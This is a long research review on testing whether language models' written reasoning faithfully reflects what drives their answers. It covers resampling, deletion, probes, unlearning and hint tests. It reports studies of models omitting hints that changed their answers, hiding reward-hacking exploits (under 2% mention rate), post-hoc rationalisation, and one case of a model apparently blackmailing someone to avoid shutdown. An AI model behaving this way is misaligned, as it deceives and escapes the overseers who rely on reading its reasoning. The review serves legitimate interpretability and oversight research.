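A changed answer is stronger evidence. If a model answers 39 when its written reasoning is edited to say 46, but nearly always answers 29 when the reasoning is left alone, then the written number affected the answer. This shows only that the edit had an effect on that question. The reasoning may still omit other influences, such as a user's remark that affected the steps themselves.

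A model can also depend on the wrong part of its text. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, separate the influence that a chain of thought accounts for from the influence it doesn't. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it. They then divide the information that earlier steps provide about later ones, and about the answer, into two parts:

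D = D₁ + D₂

D₂ is the information from steps that logically support what follows, and D₁ is any additional information from the rest of the text. The unfaithful share is D₁ / D.

Suppose the model begins "These puzzles usually come out at 29", then writes the two correct calculations and answers 29. The calculations alone are enough to justify the answer. If the answer depends on the opening remark, that influence belongs to D₁. Changing the remark to "usually come out at 31" might change the answer, and an intervention test would correctly detect that the model used its text. But a reader who followed the arithmetic would misunderstand why the model answered 29.

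In one set of experiments on mathematics and multi-step questions, a larger unfaithful share in the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was right. Checking whether answers are right is therefore a poor way to find this kind of unfaithfulness.

### Resampling single sentences

Reasoning models write hundreds of sentences, and a score for the whole chain doesn't show which ones matter. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each sentence in solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

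Their method has four steps:

1. Stop the reasoning just before a sentence S and let the model continue to a final answer, 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence whose meaning differs from S.
3. Let the model continue 100 times from just after S.
4. Compare the two sets of final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

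importance(S) = Σₐ p′(a) ln (p′(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when S is present, and p′(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. Suppose the model answers 29 in 90% of continuations with S and 31 in the rest, but gives each answer half the time when S is replaced. The importance of S is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If replacing S doesn't change the shares, its importance is 0.

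In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Its reasoning initially leads to 20, because each of the five digits normally takes four binary digits. The right answer is 19, since the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19 rises sharply after that. Early answering misses the effect of this sentence, because a model stopped there hasn't done the conversion yet and can't give the right answer.

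Across the 20 solutions, sentences that planned the work or expressed doubt about it had more influence than calculations. With early answering, by contrast, calculations caused the largest changes. These findings are compatible because a calculation can supply the number the model needs, but once the model has written a plan to do that calculation, it will usually write the calculation anyway.

The pattern may not be general, because it comes from one main model and ten problems. In legal reasoning, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* reports that the influential sentences mostly recalled facts instead of making plans. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the network's access to individual sentences and measured the effect on later ones. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling (average correlation 0.20). Bogdan and colleagues add that their analysis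 doesn't fully handle cases where several routes lead to the same answer, and doesn't formally examine error correction.

Resampling can also test whether a model acts on the reasons it gives. *Thought Branches* applies it to scenarios in which a model appears to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation had unusually little effect on what the model did next, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive.

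### Removing single sentences

Resampling takes hundreds of runs per sentence. Deleting one sentence and asking for the answer again takes fewer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models on up to six tasks, mostly with several hundred questions each. Their necessity score is the share of deletions that change the answer. Their sufficiency score is how often the model gives its original answer when it sees only one sentence of the reasoning. They combine the two as necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

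| Model | Necessity, film-review sentiment | Necessity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion version | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty divide the results into three modes. Reasoning is "genuine" if it raises accuracy and individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if it raises accuracy but individual steps don't matter, and "decorative" if it doesn't raise accuracy and individual steps don't matter. They find that most general-purpose models produce decorative reasoning, and suggest that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes it genuine.

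The low figures don't justify the word "decorative". If software deletes "3 × 12 = 36" from the pencil solution, the next sentence still contains both 36 and 29. The model can also work out the missing step from the question. Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection that, if a model had k separate routes to the answer, deleting a step could disrupt at most 1/k of them, so a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But two routes are enough if each leads to the answer by itself, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact and the answer never changes. Their inequality also gives 1,000 as the maximum number of routes, not the minimum.

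The highest figures are doubtful for a different reason. On the sentiment task, o4-mini had to decide whether a review was positive or negative. When shown one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original verdict only 1.6% of the time, though guessing would match it about half the time. Shuffling the sentences changed the verdict in 91% of cases. The most likely explanation is that many replies contained no verdict the software could read. Kimi K2.5's 0% accuracy on the same task without reasoning, under three differently worded prompts, has the same problem, since guessing should be right about half the time. The comparison between o4-mini and the other models is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes reasoning more faithful. The DeepSeek results on GSM8K are more credible, but in that test the missing sentence may also confuse the model.

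### Judged and actual importance

People and software often read a chain of thought to find the step where a solution succeeded or failed. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals that step. They collected 1,800 solutions to mathematics problems from each of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and long reasoning switched off, and a smaller set from the 1.7-billion-parameter model with it switched on. They had the model continue each solution 50 times from every step and recorded how often it reached its original answer.

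The importance of a step is its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Du and colleagues estimate the model's chance of reaching its final answer before and after a step is added. They call the step consequential if they are at least 95% sure that it changes this chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error, in sentences that look almost equally important. The first time, the chance didn't change. The second time, the model found a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

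Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in the smallest model with long reasoning off, and fewer with it on. The other steps may still have been useful, because advantage measures whether a step changed the likely outcome, not whether the solution needed it. For example, if a model always gets 3 × 12 right, its chance of answering 29 is the same before and after it writes 36, so that step has an advantage of zero even if the subtraction that follows depends on it.

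The same distinction affects another finding by Du and colleagues. With long reasoning switched on, the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved these problems before it starts to write. But each continuation includes all the remaining reasoning, so a high chance of success at the start may show only that the model will reliably work out the answer as it writes. To find out whether it already has the answer, one would have to look at its internal activity.

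Du and colleagues then asked four language models to rate each step's importance from the text, and scored the ratings on how well they identified the consequential steps. Random ratings would score about 0.02. A perfect judge would score around 0.6 instead of 1, because 50 continuations give only a rough measure of importance. The best judge scored a ninth of that 0.6 on the main test set.

Training helped, but unevenly. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers and only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right ones. Wrong solutions may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the easy-to-spot sentence that states the final answer. The judges were all language models, so the study doesn't measure how well people would do. It does show that a fluent explanation of which step was decisive, in either kind of solution, needs to be checked against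 resampled reasoning.

The model's internal activity may be a better guide. According to *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, small classifiers trained on that activity can reliably identify important sentences without hundreds of continuations for each prompt.

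## Has the model settled on its answer before it finishes writing?

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. These depend on all the text so far, so they may contain information that the model hasn't written down. Researchers look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model, such as its final answer, from the activations. If the pencil question had the options 8, 29, 31 and 43, a probe might predict 29 from the activations at "Each box holds 12 pencils", before the model has written any arithmetic.

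### Predicting the answer from partial reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a reasoning model's final answer from the first part of its chain of thought:

- **Probe.** A classifier predicts the answer from the activations of all the tokens so far.
- **Forced answer.** The model has to choose an option immediately, as in Lanham and colleagues' early-answering test.
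- **Text monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial reasoning and names the option it seems to favour, or replies "N/A" if it doesn't favour one yet. The prompt tells the monitor not to solve the question itself.

They tested DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. On a corrected version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three started out much less accurate and improved more gradually.

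Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working the answer out. They measure this by comparing how fast two accuracies rise:

gap = |ΔP − ΔM|

ΔP is the average slope of the probe's accuracy over the reasoning, and ΔM is the same slope for the monitor. If the probe is accurate from the beginning, its slope is near zero while the monitor's is steep, so the gap between them is large. The second number in each cell uses forced answers instead of the probe.

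| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 / 0.505 | 0.012 / 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 / 0.334 | 0.227 / 0.185 |

A gap of 0.417 depends partly on the monitor, which was instructed to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, so it doesn't mean that 41.7% of the reasoning is performative. A monitor that guessed sooner might have scored higher at the start and narrowed the gap. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA Diamond is still about half its gap on MMLU.

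One MMLU question asked what people meant by "New World Order". From the first step, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The delay isn't necessarily deceptive, since training rewarded the model for giving right answers, not for stating them promptly.

There was less evidence that smaller models had settled on an answer in advance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This is partly because larger models can recall more of the answers, which also complicated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. The 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions gave similar results, but most of the probes for the 14-billion version failed,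 perhaps because their training was unstable.

Boppana and colleagues also counted the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning, these made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. The abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's prediction shifts a lot is too strong for a twofold difference. Reconsiderations also tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, but to come before one for GPT-OSS.

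### Early answers that change

A probe can give a high probability to an answer that the model later drops, so a high reading does not prove that the model has settled on its answer. Another MMLU question asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it reached 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer.

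If an early answer were final, stopping the model there would not reduce accuracy. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Their abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond. Most of the answers, but not all, were therefore available early.

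Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which an answer becomes stable. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in it. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens, compared with 43–68% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, contrary to "Reasoning Theater". But they left out every question that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Performative reasoning is most likely on those questions, so the two results don't really conflict.

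Before the boundary, the models were often confident in a different answer that they later abandoned. Solutions with these abandoned answers were more than twice as long as those without. The boundary can be identified only after the model finishes writing, because finding the largest rise in confidence requires the whole chain.

They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has almost no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to AIME problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. The test before the boundary was harsher because the software also removed all the later text, where the model might have caught the errors. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28%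 of runs, which is a large share if that text has almost no effect.

Stopping early also reduced accuracy. On MATH-500, using a probe to stop at the first sign of a final answer saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such signs in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Some of the loss comes from probes that triggered too soon, but a developer can't tell in advance which answers the remaining text would have corrected.

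On some tasks, probes find no early answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times in a sequence. Their probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped above 90%. On common-sense and knowledge questions, the probe found an early signal in Qwen3-32B, but its predictions were less accurate than the model's direct answers. Xu and colleagues interpret the signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than a finished solution.

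A probe may also be picking up the next word instead of the final answer. If a model is about to write "31 would be too many", its activations must contain what it needs to write "31", even if it will eventually answer 29. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next option mentioned and the final answer. On an artificial reasoning task, they tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model just before it first mentioned a wrong option. The probes identified that option 96.6% of the time and the final answer 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

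The same objection doesn't explain the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MMLU with long reasoning switched on, the final answer was much easier to detect than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions itself. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, and an attempt to find out which difference mattered failed because some probes didn't train properly.

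### Changing the activations

Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning models decide to call an outside tool before they reason about it. A probe of the model's activations could sometimes predict the decision before the first reasoning token. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. In an example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a similar push changed the answer to a question about sport, and the model supported the new answer by writing that Lionel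 Messi is a basketball player.

In these cases, an internal state determined the answer and the reasoning followed, which is post-hoc rationalisation. But the researchers induced this behaviour, so the cases show that models can work this way but not how often they do so without intervention.

### Making a model unlearn a step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model's weights instead of its text or activations. Suppose a model has to say whether a magnet will pick up an iron nail or a copper coin, and one of its steps is "Magnets attract iron". If a researcher deletes that sentence, the model still knows the fact and can use it anyway. Their method tries to remove the fact itself:

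1. The model writes a chain of thought, and software splits it into sentences.
2. For each sentence separately, a short round of training makes its content words less probable. The training changes only one set of weights in each layer, where earlier work suggests that models store facts.
3. The altered model answers the question directly, without writing any reasoning.
4. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, the chain counts as faithful.

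They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, it changed the answer more often than adding a mistake to the text did. For LLaMA-3-8B on the ARC Challenge science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 39.6% of the chains, and adding a mistake changed it for 16.2%. Tests that only edit the text can therefore miss knowledge that the model relies on.

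Some of these changes may be side effects, because unlearning a sentence also changed the answers to between 0.5% and 5% of other questions from the same set. If each unlearning has a 3% chance of changing the answer by accident, and a chain has about five sentences, then 14% of chains (1 − 0.97⁵) would have at least one accidental change. Most of the reported figures are well above that. An unchanged answer is as hard to interpret here as it is after an edit to the text, with the added possibility that the unlearning failed.

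The larger limitation is that the altered model never writes any reasoning before it answers. The test shows that the model uses knowledge from the written steps even when it answers directly, but not that writing the steps affected its answer. For this reason, Tutek and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. They also avoided arithmetic, which is harder to unlearn than facts, so the method provides little evidence about the kind of problem where written steps help most.

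People were poor at spotting the steps that mattered. Their ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of making the model unlearn that step.

### Why hard problems may need the text

A model with L layers can carry out at most L stages of calculation in a row before it produces a token. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. The model can use the tokens it has already written when it runs through its layers again, so after T written tokens the longest possible sequence is L × (T + 1) stages.

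When someone repeatedly rearranges five cups with a ball under one of them, each move acts on the result of the one before. If there are enough moves, a model of fixed depth probably can't work out where the ball ends up in a single forward pass, but it can if it writes down the ball's position after every move.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written steps add to what transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can compute. In the table, n is the length of the input.

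| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that very shallow parallel circuits can solve |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Any task that means updating one of a fixed number of states, such as the position of the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of operations that is at most a power of n |

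In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. They credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing earlier that transformers can solve a particular problem in modular arithmetic with a chain of thought but probably can't without one. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks, three of them serial, such as combining a series of rearrangements. On the serial tasks, models without written steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with written steps needed only a few layers.

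The claimed limits on transformers without written steps depend on unproved conjectures in complexity theory. The claims about what written steps make possible show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The limits also apply to problems that keep growing while the model stays the same size. Maya's question takes only two operations, which fit easily into one run, so the theory gives no reason to think a current model must write anything to answer it. This fits the probing results, in which early answers appeared on recall questions but not on long counts.

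### Meaningless tokens and mechanisms

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues trained models that could do as well on certain tasks by writing only filler as by writing a chain of thought. In their January 2026 survey of mechanisms, Pan and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that the extra computation may matter more than the content of the steps.

That conclusion is too broad for serial problems. A row of dots is the same whatever the model has calculated, so it can't carry a result from one run to the next. Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but the longest sequence of calculations is still L stages. To track the ball through a long series of moves, the model has to write tokens that depend on where the ball is. The theory shows that this text must carry information, but the information could be in a code that no reader understands.

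Other studies in the survey found "iteration heads", parts of the network that read the latest written result to produce the next one, such as reading "Step 4" to write "Step 5". In tasks that require tracking a changing state, particular groups of neurons correspond to particular states and update with each written step. Pan and colleagues conclude that models use their written steps as an external memory, alongside the parallel routes mentioned earlier. They caution that much of the research on mechanisms uses small models and artificial tasks, and that finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

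## Does the reasoning mention a hint that changed the answer?

Probing and editing activations require access to the inside of a model. The hint test needs only a prompt that researchers can change and reasoning that they can read. Suppose Maya's question has the options 8, 29, 31 and 43:

1. The model answers the question as it stands and picks 29.
2. The researcher adds a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is 31", and asks again.
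3. If the model now answers 31, the case counts as influenced. The researcher sets all other cases aside.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the new reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The result is the share of cases influenced by the hint in which the reasoning acknowledges it. A case counts only if the model switches to the hinted answer, because leaving out the hint isn't a fault in the reasoning if the hint had no influence. If the model still answers 29, it may have ignored the professor, and if it changes to 43, something else probably caused the change.

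*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) instead counts every trial. Eleven models mentioned a hint in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials, but answered yes 99.4% of the time when asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. Mehta concludes that models see influential information and choose not to report it. But the 1,908 trials include some in which the hint did not affect the answer. The hint was also still in the conversation when the models were asked about it, so a model could have found it only then.

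Even a switch to the hinted option isn't always due to the hint, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Suppose that asking again without a hint changes 9% of answers, spread evenly over the other three options, so that 3% move to 31. If 12% move to 31 when the hint is present, about a quarter of those would have moved anyway. The test counts the reasoning in those cases as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the professor, even though the hint didn't cause the switch.

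### From reordered options to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they reordered the options in the exemplars so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B for the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the reordering. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models still wrote detailed arguments for that answer. In another version, the prompt suggested an answer, and the models changed their answers without mentioning the suggestion in their reasoning.

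The suggested answers are stronger evidence than the pattern in answer positions. A model might pick up that pattern without being able to describe it, but a suggestion is already in words, so the model could have repeated it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

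They also tested whether reinforcement learning would make models mention hints more often. Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the rate modestly before it levelled off. The result was worse for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't favour reasoning that mentions the hint, so there is little reason to expect this kind of training to make models disclose hints.

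### Twelve open-weight models

Results from two early-2025 models may not hold for reasoning models in general. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. It used 498 questions, 300 from MMLU and all 198 from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option.

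Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and together they influenced 10,276 answers. The sixth moved the wrong option to position A, which changed so few answers (186) that Young left it out of the comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported. Young gives three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the first test, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The hint about a stolen answer key, for instance, included an explicit instruction to use the information. A model seems more likely to mention an instruction it follows than an answer it picks up from a tag.

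The number of parameters a model used for each token explained only about 7% of the variation in acknowledgement rates. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo-3.1, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Newer models had higher rates than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% with R1 to 89.9% with V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen's rose from 56.3% with QwQ to 68.3% with Qwen3.5. Young attributes such differences to training, which is plausible, but the models differ in so many ways that the test can't isolate the cause.

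Young also searched the reasoning and the final reply separately for words such as "professor" and "grader". On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, although a short reply to a multiple-choice question normally leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the reply will usually not learn about the hint.

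### What the judge counts

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), three classifiers labelled the same 10,276 cases:

- **Keywords (74.4%).** Software looks for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- **Keywords, then judges (82.6%).** If no pattern matches, three language models vote on whether the reasoning depends on the hint.
- **Claude Sonnet 4 (69.7%).** One language model judges every case by whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

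The next table compares the last two by type of hint, with the wording adapted to Maya's question.

| Hint | What the prompt says | Cases | Keywords, then judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose 31 in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes the answer is 31 | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list 31 as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
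| Grader | The automated grading system expects 31 | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Someone got 31 from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The table leaves out the keyword classifier because its published figures are inconsistent. Its rates for the five types of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, but its rates for the 12 models imply 74.4%.

The gap is widest for the professor's suggestion. The two classifiers in the table agreed on 56.5% of those cases. Given how often each one finds an acknowledgement, they would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two classifiers achieve:

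κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The disagreement ran almost entirely one way. In 883 cases only the keyword-based classifier found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

In a typical disputed chain of thought, the model notes the professor's suggestion of B, works through the chemistry and concludes, "I also arrive at B." The keyword search accepts this reasoning because it mentions the hint. Claude rejects it because the text presents B as the result of the model's own analysis. Young calls the first standard mention and the second dependence, and considers both defensible.

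Which standard is better depends on the purpose. A mention of the hint is enough to warn a reader that it might have affected the answer, but an accurate account of why the model chose B requires more. The model gave a different answer before it saw the hint, so "I also arrive at B" is probably misleading, and the stricter standard correctly excludes it, unless the model would have changed its answer on a second attempt anyway.

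Claude's judgements could also be too generous. In one example, a model wrote that option D seemed "most consistent with the expected format". Claude took this as a reference to the hidden answer tags, but a reader who hadn't seen the tags would be unlikely to guess they existed. No humans labelled the cases, so we can't tell from the data which classifier makes fewer mistakes.

The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first with keywords and judges (98.9%) but seventh with Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The companion paper contradicts the claim in "Lie to Me" that relative rankings are stable across the two classifiers. The improvements from older to newer DeepSeek and Qwen models do appear with both classifiers.

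Young's explanation for the differences between hints is less secure. With Claude as the judge, models acknowledged social pressure (the professor and the earlier answer) least often and rule-breaking (the grader and the stolen key) most often. Young suggests that training encourages models to point out ethical violations, while admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently. But with the other classifier, the professor's suggestion has the highest acknowledgment rate, so the pattern may depend more on how models mention a hint than on whether they mention it.

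Nearly all these hints pointed to wrong answers, and models may treat helpful hints differently. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers (2025) on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A high acknowledgment rate for harmful hints may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for helpful ones.

### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

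Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts reasoning as unfaithful when it may only be incomplete. Any short account of a network's parallel calculations must leave some of them out, so reasoning that omits the professor might still describe other parts of the process correctly.

They first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two versions of Llama 3 and one of Gemma 3. The hints were a professor's suggestion, an answer in metadata tags, and black squares that marked the right option in the exemplars and the hinted option in the question. For every combination of model, dataset and hint, the reasoning didn't acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint influenced the answer.

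Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that had failed. One replaced the reasoning with three dots, and the other made the model unlearn individual steps. Replacing the reasoning changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for the smallest Llama model with the black squares. For that model, unlearning at least one step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test applied, for every dataset and hint.

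These tests and the hint test measure different things, so their results don't conflict. An answer can depend on the written steps even when the steps don't mention that the professor's remark influenced them.

### More attempts at the same question

If models leave out hints only because each account is selective, some of their other attempts should include them. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint:

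faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If 2 of 10 switched samples mention the professor, the score is 0.2 for one attempt and 0.67 (1 − 70/210) for four.

With the professor's hint, Gemma's score approached 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and black-squares hints, all three models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with the professor's hint as evidence of incompleteness. They argue that if the models mentioned hints only by chance, the scores for all three hints should rise similarly.

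That argument is weak, because different rates of mention alone can produce both patterns. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. If the chance per chain is 0.1%, the chance of at least one mention is 1.6%. The paper also suggests that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but sampling more chains doesn't make each chain longer. And a user normally reads one chain, so a mention in one of the other 15 doesn't help them.

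The judge's errors add to the uncertainty. Its labels matched the researchers' 80% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when few chains mention the hint. Only 36% of the chains it identified as acknowledging the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. That check doesn't cover the scores for repeated attempts, where one false detection among 16 chains counts as a success.

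### How much of the effect goes through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava also tested the claim that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is only post-hoc rationalisation. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates a direct effect from one that passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the reasoning. Let R be the reasoning a model writes for the question Q, and Rₕ the reasoning it writes for Qₕ, the same question with a hint towards answer h. The two effects are:

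direct effect = E[p(h | Qₕ, R) − p(h | Q, R)]

indirect effect = E[p(h | Q, Rₕ) − p(h | Q, R)]

where E is the average over questions. To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they leave the hint out but supply the reasoning that the model wrote when it was there.

Suppose the model gives the answer 31 a probability of 5% with the original question and reasoning. Adding the professor's remark to the question, with the same reasoning, raises this to 25%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the remark raises the probability from 5% to 45%, so the indirect effect is 40 points.

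With the professor's hint, the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, was statistically significant for all three small models on all three datasets. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. The metadata hint influenced answers mostly directly, while the black squares did so mostly through the reasoning. The reasoning also shifted answers by making the other options less likely.

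Results from two larger models were mixed. A compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 showed indirect effects for all three hints. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the only reasoning model tested, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely. Findings from small ordinary models may therefore not carry over to reasoning models, which are the models people most want to monitor.

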